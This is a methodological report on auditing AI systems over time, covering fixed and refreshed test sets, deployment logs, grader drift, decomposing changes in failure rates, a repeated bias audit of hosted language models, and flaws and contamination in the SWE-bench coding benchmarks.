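# Fixed Test Sets, Refreshed Test Sets and Deployment Logs in the Oversight of AI Systems

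## Fixed sets, refreshed sets and deployment logs

An audit of an AI system usually produces a failure rate, the share of responses that count as failures under some definition of harm or error. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides which responses count. Auditors repeat the measurement because developers keep updating their systems and people keep finding new uses for them. Each time, auditors can rerun the old cases, assemble new ones, or skip testing and sample what the system did for real users.

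Most evaluation still takes place before release, on benchmarks. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that this gives a narrow view, since many of the behaviours that matter most appear only once a system is exposed to changing data and real users. An auditor who monitors a system throughout its use needs to know where the cases came from to interpret a rise or fall in the rate.

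### The designs

A fixed set, or frozen set, is a collection of test cases whose content and scoring stay the same each time it is used. Traditional benchmarks are fixed sets. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) describes them as datasets that are released once and reused indefinitely. A refreshed set is one whose maintainers replace or add cases, either on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new model scoring close to full marks. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, for example, build questions from recent web material and issue updates every few weeks or so.

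A deployment log is a stored record of real use. It contains inputs, outputs and, for agents (systems that act through software tools), tool calls. Logs seldom cover all use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded the Enterprise product, temporary chats, traffic from outside software and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining conversations.

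A dated cohort falls between a deployment log and a fixed set. It consists of all the cases that an auditor draws from one stated period of real use and keeps together unchanged. WildChat, a public example, contains a million conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who received free access to ChatGPT and consented to publication of their transcripts. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) took roughly 100,000 of these conversations and had newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. The cases are now as fixed as those of any benchmark, but the proportions of different kinds of cases come from what users did in 2023 and 2024. An auditor with access to logs could draw a new cohort every quarter and keep the old ones, which would give a refreshed set whose parts stay comparable.

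Test sets age through staleness, contamination and saturation. Staleness means that a test set resembles current use less than it once did. Sheahan and Carroll's predictions were worst where use had moved furthest from WildChat. Contamination means that test cases or their answers are in a model's training data. It is a standing risk for coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from public software projects. Testers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it, and *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a multilingual benchmark, adds that the risk compounds as a benchmark gets older. Saturation means that systems score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them.

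Refreshing the cases helps with all of this, but good new cases are hard to produce. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, point out that building new coding problems by hand is prohibitively expensive, while quality is hard to guarantee with automated pipelines. They recommend fixed sets for comparing methods under a stable protocol and refreshed sets for testing the latest models, where contamination is the bigger worry. A new web page may repeat an old one, so a recent date does not prove that a case is clean, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes.

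### What an auditor may want to know

Auditors come with different questions, and a design that suits one may be useless for another.

To learn whether the system has changed, the auditor needs to send it the same inputs twice. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that does this for hosted models, which customers reach over the internet and cannot inspect. The monitor sends the same set of prompts to every model it tracks, before and after any change. This can show that a model's behaviour has changed without showing whether it has improved.

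An auditor can find out whether use has changed by sorting the inputs in the deployment log into kinds and counting them, without grading anything. Finding out how often harm occurs now requires an estimate of prevalence, the share of real use in which a given behaviour occurs. That estimate needs graded records from the log, because a test author does not know in what proportions people ask for things. The failure rate on a set of deliberately difficult prompts is not an estimate of prevalence.

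To find out whether a new system is better than the last one, the auditor gives both the same cases under the same conditions. Whether the cases are old or new, the result holds for that mix of cases, and a different mix could change it.

### Four sources of a changed score

When the measured rate changes from one audit to the next, the cause may be the system, the inputs, the grader or sampling error, and often several of these at once.

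"The system" covers more than the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that a provider may make to a deployed model: fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, quantization (storing the model's numbers at lower precision), distillation (training one model to imitate another) and edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Any of these can produce system drift, a change over time in how the system responds to the same input, and the provider may not tell customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 hosted endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their parameters.

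The alteration can be small. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that on 16 April 2026 it added an instruction to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt coding quality, and the company withdrew it four days later. Two other changes that spring had also degraded the product, each for a different part of the traffic, and Anthropic's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

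Input drift is a change over time in what users or the environment give the system. It can be large even without a new model. For the typical category of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one deployment and the next. OpenAI also edited system prompts during those deployments, so the variation within them cannot all be attributed to input drift.

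The grader can move the score on its own. A grader has a sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and a specificity, the share of acceptable responses that it passes. Applied to failures, the relation that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out is:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

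If the true failure rate is 0.80% and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, the measured rate is 0.72% + 0.50%, or 1.22%, and two-fifths of the apparent failures are false alarms. If a new version of the grader has a specificity of 99.4%, the measured rate rises to 1.32%, even though the system and its users behave as before. When failures are rare, false alarms matter most, because nearly all the responses are acceptable and the grader could wrongly flag any of them.

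An auditor also cannot predict whether a new grader will be more lenient or stricter than the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three model families score the same frozen pool of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma tended to be stricter, though on the wider pool the difference could have been chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a problem that adjusting the average cannot fix. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that an upgrade within one family of hosted graders shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

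To detect changes in the grader, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a small fixed set of stored items with human labels, which the current grader rescores at regular intervals. The system under audit cannot affect those items, so if their scores change, the grader has changed.

Sampling error is the chance variation in a measured rate. Another sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different rate, and a language model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions.

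A fixed set by definition keeps both the inputs and the scoring constant, but if the grader is a hosted model, the auditor has to pin its version, and the provider may not allow that for long. A dated cohort does the same with the mix of cases from its own period. With a refreshed set, the inputs change at every refresh, and the auditor can recover a clean comparison only by running the old system on the new cases. With a log, the system, the inputs and the sample all change together, and the auditor controls only the grader. No design removes sampling error. Reusing the same cases keeps chance differences in case selection from affecting the comparison, but the responses still vary by chance.

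### Splitting a change into system and mix

With the grader pinned and the samples large, the system and the inputs are left, and arithmetic can separate them. It starts from the fact that uses differ. Teachers who plan lessons with a model and programmers who write software with it meet different failures, and Vadlamani and colleagues warn that audits of one overall rate need careful handling for that reason. The overall rate is a weighted average:

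overall rate = sum over categories of (share of use × failure rate in that category)

Here is an invented system with two categories of use, before and after an update.

| | Share of use, before | Share of use, after | Failure rate, before | Failure rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 40% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Chat | 80% | 60% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Before the update, coding contributes 0.20 × 2.0% = 0.40% and chat 0.80 × 0.5% = 0.40%, so the log rate is 0.80%. Afterwards, coding contributes 0.60% and chat 0.24%, so the log rate rises to 0.84% even though the system now fails less often at both kinds of work.

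On the old mix, the new system would have a failure rate of 0.20 × 1.5% + 0.80 × 0.4% = 0.62%. Changing only the system therefore lowers the rate from 0.80% to 0.62%, a fall of 0.18 points. Changing only the mix then raises it from 0.62% to 0.84%, a rise of 0.22 points. Together, these changes produce the 0.04-point rise in the log. People have moved towards coding, where the system fails nearly four times as often as it does in chat, and this shift has more than offset the improvement in the system.

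So one auditor samples the log and reports that failures rose from 0.80% to 0.84% of conversations, while another runs the new system on a cohort from before the update and reports that they fell to 0.62%. Both are right. The first figure is the rate users now experience, which anyone responsible for harm to users needs to know. The second bears on whether the update was an improvement, because it compares the two systems on the same requests. The rise to 0.84% is not evidence that the update did damage. On today's mix of requests the old system would fail in 1.10% of conversations, so withdrawing the update would make things worse.

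The sizes of the two parts depend on the order of the steps. If the mix changes first, the rate rises from 0.80% to 1.10%, then falls to 0.84% with the new system, so the mix contributes +0.30 percentage points and the system −0.26. The Kitagawa decomposition, which *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies to changes in jobs, deals with this by reporting a third part, the interaction. Here the parts are −0.18 for the system at the old mix, +0.30 for the mix at the old failure rates, and −0.08 for the interaction. Most of the interaction arises because coding's share grew as coding became more reliable.

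This kind of split is closely related to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition in economics, which *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects to work on machine-learning performance. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show that the choice of reference group can reverse the decomposition's conclusion, and that small samples and badly specified models do not fully explain the reversals. The same can happen here. Suppose the update cuts coding failures from 2% to 1% but raises chat failures from 0.5% to 0.8%. The new system's overall failure rate is then 0.04 percentage points higher than the old system's on the old mix, but 0.22 points lower on the new mix. An auditor who publishes a split should therefore name the reference mix, and preferably choose it before seeing the results.

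The split also depends on the categories. If coding requests have become harder, the 1.5% failure rate in the log includes some input drift, which the calculation attributes to the system. Running the new system on the old coding cases would reveal this. If it fails on 1.2% of them, the remaining 0.3 points come from harder requests or from differences between the test environment and the live product. Williams and colleagues found that such differences caused most of their largest errors.

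New kinds of use are harder to handle because they have no old failure rate to put in the formula. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) works out similar algebra for a single prediction model applied to new data. It compares performance only over the inputs that the old and new data share, and keeps a separate term for inputs that were rare or absent before. That term can matter most. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, the six categories of misbehaviour most closely tied to agentic work had prediction errors about 37 times as large as the rest. WildChat contains little work of that kind, and reweighting its conversations cannot supply the missing failure rates, which have to come from recent logs or new cases.

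## Repeating one fixed bias audit on hosted models, 2025 to 2026

An auditor who reruns the same cases does not have to separate the effect of changes in the system from the effect of changes in the mix of cases. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same bias audit on hosted language models three times over thirteen months. The prompt told each model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, described a start-up and its founder, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. In the basic version, the start-up was always the same AI language-learning tool, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

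The 216 founder profiles cover every combination of two genders, six origin groups, three names for each gender and origin, two tiers of university and three countries. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each model received every profile 25 times, so a full run took 5,400 calls. Facchini ran four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. In a third wave, on 18 and 19 October 2026, six models judged the original pitch and five new ones, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

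Facchini saved the prompts at each wave, and the files from the two September waves are byte-identical. A fixed rule extracted the decision and the amount from each reply, so the grading method could not change either. The remaining explanations for a changed score are a change in the system and sampling error.

The main quantity is the elite premium, the extra money that models offer to founders from elite universities. Facchini reports it as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, a d of 0.20 is small. Facchini does not call the premium unfair, since education is not a protected attribute and there might be an economic case for the premium. Facchini wanted to find out how long a measurement of it stays accurate.

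### What happened to the four original models

A year later, only one of the four models was still available by the route the audit had used. Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411 on 31 May 2026, and Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash the next day. Facchini had used DeepSeek-V3.1 through the hosting company Together AI, which withdrew it from that access route on 14 May. OpenAI still served gpt-4.1 under its dated name, but in October it announced a shutdown for 14 January 2027. After that date, no auditor will be able to repeat the 2025 audit on any of its original models by the original route.

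Fixed test sets have this limit whatever cases they contain. The evaluation organisation METR had the same problem in 2026, when it changed its task suite and could not rerun retired models on the new one. Organisations that hold a model's weights and run it themselves can avoid the problem, because they decide when the model changes.

Facchini also compared the notice that providers promise before retiring a generally available model with the notice they gave.

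| Provider or host | Stated minimum notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (gpt-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (mistral-large-2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None yet; the audited model is still active |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months (gemini-2.0-flash) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown; documents give only the removal date (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

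OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Most of these commitments give an auditor little assurance, because they appear in documentation that the provider can edit. None of the contracts that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Facchini was the only human coder and had help from a language model. The review covered only public documents, so it would miss any better terms that large customers may have negotiated.

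### One model under one name

Facchini separates two ways a hosted model can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes something around it, such as the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. The old name still works, and customers can learn of the switch from Google's changelog but not from the model's replies.

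For gpt-4.1, the elite premium fell from d = 0.47 (about €17,000) in September 2025 to 0.37 (about €13,000) in September 2026. The premium for founders with French names over those with White American names fell from 0.30 to zero. Facchini tested nine such effects together, covering education, gender, origin and university country, and found that the overall pattern had changed (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 200 comparisons.

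None of the nine tests is significant after correction when founder names are the unit of analysis. The correction is needed because running nine tests raises the chance of a false positive. The unit matters because the 5,400 replies in a run involve only 36 names, and a conclusion about founders in general has to account for variation between names. The fall in the elite premium is significant after correction if each call is treated as an independent observation (p = 0.029), but not if names are the unit (p = 0.585). The audit was also too small to reliably detect the observed change of 0.10 in the elite premium. With names as the unit, the change would have had to be about 0.18 for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even before correction.

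The results also call for caution because Facchini's software did not log which model answered in the first wave. Billing records support the identity of three of the four models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the evidence for gpt-4.1 is the saved collection code. Facchini also wrote the hypotheses in their current form after seeing the data from both Septembers. The joint p-value appears to come from the standard F distribution, although Facchini used a bootstrap method for the single effects because there were only 36 names.

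Even if the change is real, its cause is unknown. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. If that was the cause, the change would be version drift. But OpenAI could also have put a different model behind the same dated name, and the outputs alone are not enough to rule this out.

The October rerun is some evidence that the change was more than ordinary variation. Five weeks after the second wave, gpt-4.1's elite premium was 0.38, and none of the nine effects differed detectably from September. The elite premium had changed about ten times as much over the year as it did in those five weeks. For gender and two of the origin effects, however, the changes over the year and over the five weeks were similar in size.

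Other models were much less steady. The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, a change that survives correction at the level of names. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17. Facchini treats this fall as instability, because the same model's premium had moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Both models' premiums changed more in five weeks than gpt-4.1's did in a year. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not estimate how much runs normally vary, and a single interval of little change in gpt-4.1 is weak evidence about that variation.

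### Does the bias outlast the evidence?

When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to a newer one, so Facchini compared each original with its successor. The OpenAI figures in this table come from September 2026, when both models were available. The other three rows compare the original's figures from September 2025 with its successor's from September 2026.

| Provider | Models | Elite premium (d) | Elite premium (euros) |
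|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash → gemini-3.7-flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 → V4-Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral | large-2411 → large-2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

Whether the bias grew depends on whether it is measured in euros or by d. Mistral's newer model offers elite founders a smaller premium in euros than the old one did, but its d more than doubled because the amounts it offers vary much less. OpenAI's newer model offers a larger premium in euros than its old one, but its d is lower. An auditor who plans to repeat a fixed test should therefore decide at the start which measure to use, and keep the raw amounts so that others can check the result.

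The full pattern of nine effects differed between original and successor in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons. Its bias also shifted from the amount awarded toward the decision to fund. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the newer one 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the elite premium fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported a large improvement.

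Facchini concludes that the bias persists across a class of models, but that evidence for it applies only to a particular model and expires. The persistence is well supported for this bias and this task. The elite premium was positive in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, which covered ten models from five providers. With the six pitches used in October, it was positive in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and 33 of the 36 results survived correction. The other three all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

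But Facchini chose the elite premium as a test case partly because it was large and common to all the models, so its reappearance in their successors is not very surprising and does not show that biases in general persist. The origin effects were less durable. They are based on three names per gender in each group, and in 13 of the 16 runs, dropping one name reversed the sign of at least one origin effect.

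The claim that evidence expires covers two different situations. For the three models that had gone, the 2025 results describe something customers could no longer use by the same route. For gpt-4.1, the 2025 result was still a fair guide a year later. The elite premium had the same direction and about four-fifths of its former size, and a further test ruled out a change as large as 0.20. A verdict based on whether d exceeded 0.20 would have been the same in both years. The finding about French names, however, was badly out of date. How long an audit remains useful therefore depends on which of its results people use and how precise they need those results to be.

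### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

People can easily misread a real change in a fixed-set comparison. In an earlier example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions, including whether a number is prime. In the paper's first version, from July 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 such prime-number questions fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

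In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the models could not use shortcuts such as the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, and the June version almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of the four versions usually carried out the divisions needed to find the answer. On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

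The code test had a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues sent each reply unaltered to an automatic judge, so a correct program with formatting marks around it counted as a failure. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, apparently in large part because the June version added these marks. In 2024 the *Harvard Data Science Review* published a later version of the study with more tasks, including opinion surveys, according to the abstract in infoDOCKET's *Journal Article*.

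Neither objection disproves the change in behaviour. A company that fed GPT-4's replies straight into its own software would have found in June that much of the code no longer ran, whatever the model was capable of. But the results on the fixed set were not enough to infer a change in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ability to stay largely the same between updates, because it comes from the initial training, which is too expensive to repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can change how a model responds to a given prompt.

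Facchini's audit is partly protected against this mistake because it measures the difference between elite and non-elite founders within each run. By September 2026 gpt-4.1 was offering about 5% less money on average, but a cut that affects both groups alike would not by itself create or remove a premium. The original test on primes had no such comparison group. If it had included composites, the change in the default answer would have been obvious immediately.

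### When to repeat an audit

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an independent auditor must have examined an automated employment tool for bias no more than a year before its use, a requirement enforced from 5 July 2023 (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, 2023). The law covers tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen job candidates or evaluate employees for promotion (Jones Day, *New York City Releases Final Rules on Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). It also requires that information about the audit be public and that candidates or employees receive notice (final rules, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023).

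This law does not cover venture funding, but Facchini's dates show how an audit could remain valid under a simple one-year rule after the audited models were withdrawn. If a fund had audited the four models in September 2025, its audit would have been valid until September 2026, but three of the models were no longer available by 1 June. The fund could therefore have relied for at least three and a half months on an audit of models it no longer used.

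Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. Deprecation notices, announced redirects and changes in a model's technical fingerprint would each trigger a new audit. This would have worked for the two retirements that providers announced in February 2026 and for Google's redirect in October. It would have missed whatever altered gpt-4.1's results during the year, for which Facchini found no dated announcement. Facchini also recommends logging the model name returned with each reply, but this would not have revealed the change in Claude's results, which occurred within five weeks while the name stayed the same.

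A rule that depends on announcements also lets the provider control the timing, and the provider has no contractual duty to announce changes. A deadline is crude, but a regulator can enforce it by comparing two dates. The evidence supports keeping the deadline as an outer limit and adding re-audits when the model changes. The European Union's AI Act requires continued monitoring of high-risk systems.

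For unannounced changes, the auditor needs a trigger based on measurement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes limits on how far a model may move from its evaluated state before it must be evaluated again. The limits are mainly for future models that would keep learning from their users. For today's models, the post treats an evaluation as valid until the next discrete update, which Facchini's results give some reason to doubt. The monitors that already track hosted models could supply the measurement. The auditor would first have to run a monitor long enough to learn how much the model normally varies. Otherwise, a model as unsteady as GPT-5.6 Sol would repeatedly trigger false alarms.

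When a new version arrives, the most informative re-audit runs the old and new models side by side. This requires the old model to still be available, and of Facchini's four comparisons, only OpenAI's met that condition. Auditors have the notice period to run the comparison, and customers of gpt-4.1 had three months' notice.

In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) used simulations to study how reliable such paired audits are for simpler prediction models. In each reporting period, the auditor gives the original and the updated model the same fresh, labelled cases and measures each model's gap between two demographic groups, for example in the share of qualified people it accepts. The result is the updated model's gap minus the original's, averaged over the periods.

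Even with a well-matched comparison, this figure can be too low. If the original model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 percentage points, an audit with 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period will on average report an increase of only about 3 points. The original model's two groups will differ slightly by chance in any sample, and the calculation counts each difference as a positive gap regardless of which group is ahead, so the differences do not average out to zero. Adding more periods of the same size makes the estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 5 points.

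An audit's conclusions also depend on the statistical method. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits with 1,250 cases per period and counted a change as meaningful if it exceeded half a percentage point. One common way of calculating a 95% interval contained the true value 92.20% of the time. It led to 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and left the other 1,919 audits undecided. A second method, applied to the same data and giving intervals of the same width, contained the true value 84.55% of the time. It led to 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, including 13 false findings that the update had reduced disparity. An organisation that wanted a clear answer might well prefer the second method despite its additional errors.

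Ceross and Zhu ask auditors to decide how large a change must be to count as meaningful before they see the results, and to accept "inconclusive" as an outcome. They also ask for separate figures for each group, because a gap can narrow when the model gets worse for the group it used to serve better.

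## SWE-bench Verified and the coding tests that replaced it

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Its tasks became less useful as new models kept arriving, whereas in Facchini's audit the cases stayed usable but the models became unavailable. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model announcements, but OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026.

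### From release to retirement

Each task comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. Someone reported a problem (an issue) in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a contributor solved it with a proposed code change (a pull request) that included tests. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. To pass, it must make the failing tests succeed without breaking those that already passed.

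The parent set, SWE-bench, dates from 2023 and has 2,294 of these tasks. OpenAI used it to track whether its models could work autonomously, which it treats as a safety risk, and noticed that some tasks were close to impossible. In one, a hidden test required a warning whose exact wording did not appear in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three judging each. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one of the three found a serious flaw. That removed 68.3% of the tasks screened, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest.

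GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the new one. The model was the same, so its score doubled because the tasks had changed. OpenAI argues that it had not simply kept the easy tasks, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%. Better models account for only part of that rise, because scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files and run commands. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the tasks depending on the scaffold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test independently, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that it uses 484 of the 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Scores from before and after such an upgrade may not be comparable, even if the tasks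 are the same.

### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only 6 percentage points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these tasks (82) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 26, they checked for features that the description left out, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

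These 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it that way. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. The true share may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

Choosing tasks that a model had failed also made OpenAI more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient, because a lenient test lets incorrect code pass. Jarmak cites a 2025 study in which Yu and colleagues strengthened SWE-bench's tests and reran old submissions. They had to correct 24.4% of the entries for SWE-bench Verified because incorrect code had passed. Scores on the benchmark can therefore be too high as well as too low.

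OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the original fix in its instructions and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model had not been given. GPT-5.2 produced one fix from a short piece of the task's description, including the exact condition the programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and the programmer's comment on it, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier.

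A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answers away, and people reviewed the published examples. The examples are therefore good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. But OpenAI did not say how many tasks were affected, so nobody can tell from the examples how much of a score came from memory. The Decoder also saw a possible strategic motive for retiring the test, since contamination can make OpenAI's rivals look better, especially developers of open models.

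### What new tasks can repair

New tasks avoid contamination, at least until developers train on them. They also expose overfitting from reuse, which can happen without a leak. Developers who test an agent repeatedly on one set keep only the changes that raise its score. Jarmak explains that this fits the agent to those tasks even if its model's weights never change.

Saturation is harder to fix because the new tasks must also be more difficult, or models would soon score just as high on them.

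SWE-bench Verified had defective tests from the start, but they mattered little while models were weak. GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 tasks in 2024, so the 82 tasks with defective tests could explain at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and those 82 could explain most of them. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best result at the time.

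GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the flawed tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. When a test requires a detail that is missing from the description, a model trained on the fix can supply it, while other models have to guess. Such defects therefore increase the scoring advantage that a model gets from contamination.

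### The recommendation of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks, 731 of which are public, are longer and more realistic. OpenAI's probes had found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers also reviewed each one separately.

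| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public part |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Judged flawed or broken | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4%, 34.1% |
| Best scores | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) to 80.9% (February 2026) | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |

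OpenAI used different methods to choose the tasks it reviewed from each set, so the percentages are not a fair comparison of the sets' quality. They do show that replacing a test can reduce contamination and still leave many defects.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is too high to have come only from sound tasks. It amounts to about 587 passes, but the engineers judged all but 482 tasks broken, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the figure is at least 56. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass, but the engineers named this as the most common fault in only about 69 tasks. The other passes on broken tasks were on tasks with different faults, such as overly strict tests or incomplete instructions, where the model may have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from nearby code or seen it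 in training.

OpenAI attributes the defects to the benchmark's use of pull requests. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to allow for every other correct solution. The company now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. Projects that keep collecting pull requests automatically will continue to have the same defects.

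### Collecting tasks by date

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe one such project, which they built at the technology company Nebius. Their software works as follows.

1. It downloads about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues from before May 2025. It keeps those that resolve a single issue, include tests and change between 1 and 15 files, which leaves about 153,400.
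2. It separates each pull request into the fix and the tests.
3. A language model reads the project's installation files and writes up to three sets of set-up instructions. If the installation or the tests run into an error, the model revises the instructions using the error log. This works for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
4. The software runs the tests before and after applying the human fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests then pass, and no other test breaks.
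5. A second model, trained on the human judgements collected for SWE-bench Verified, labels each task for clarity, difficulty and the correctness of its tests.

The resulting dataset contains 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. Badertdinov and colleagues selected 294 tasks from 169 projects for the benchmark. They run every model themselves in the same simple scaffold, which removes one of the differences that make scores on SWE-bench Verified hard to compare.

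The automatic labels are a poor substitute for human screening. On 413 examples that the developers had already judged, the labelling model was right about the correctness of the tests 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a baseline that always gives the more common answer. It was right about clarity 79% of the time, no better than the baseline.

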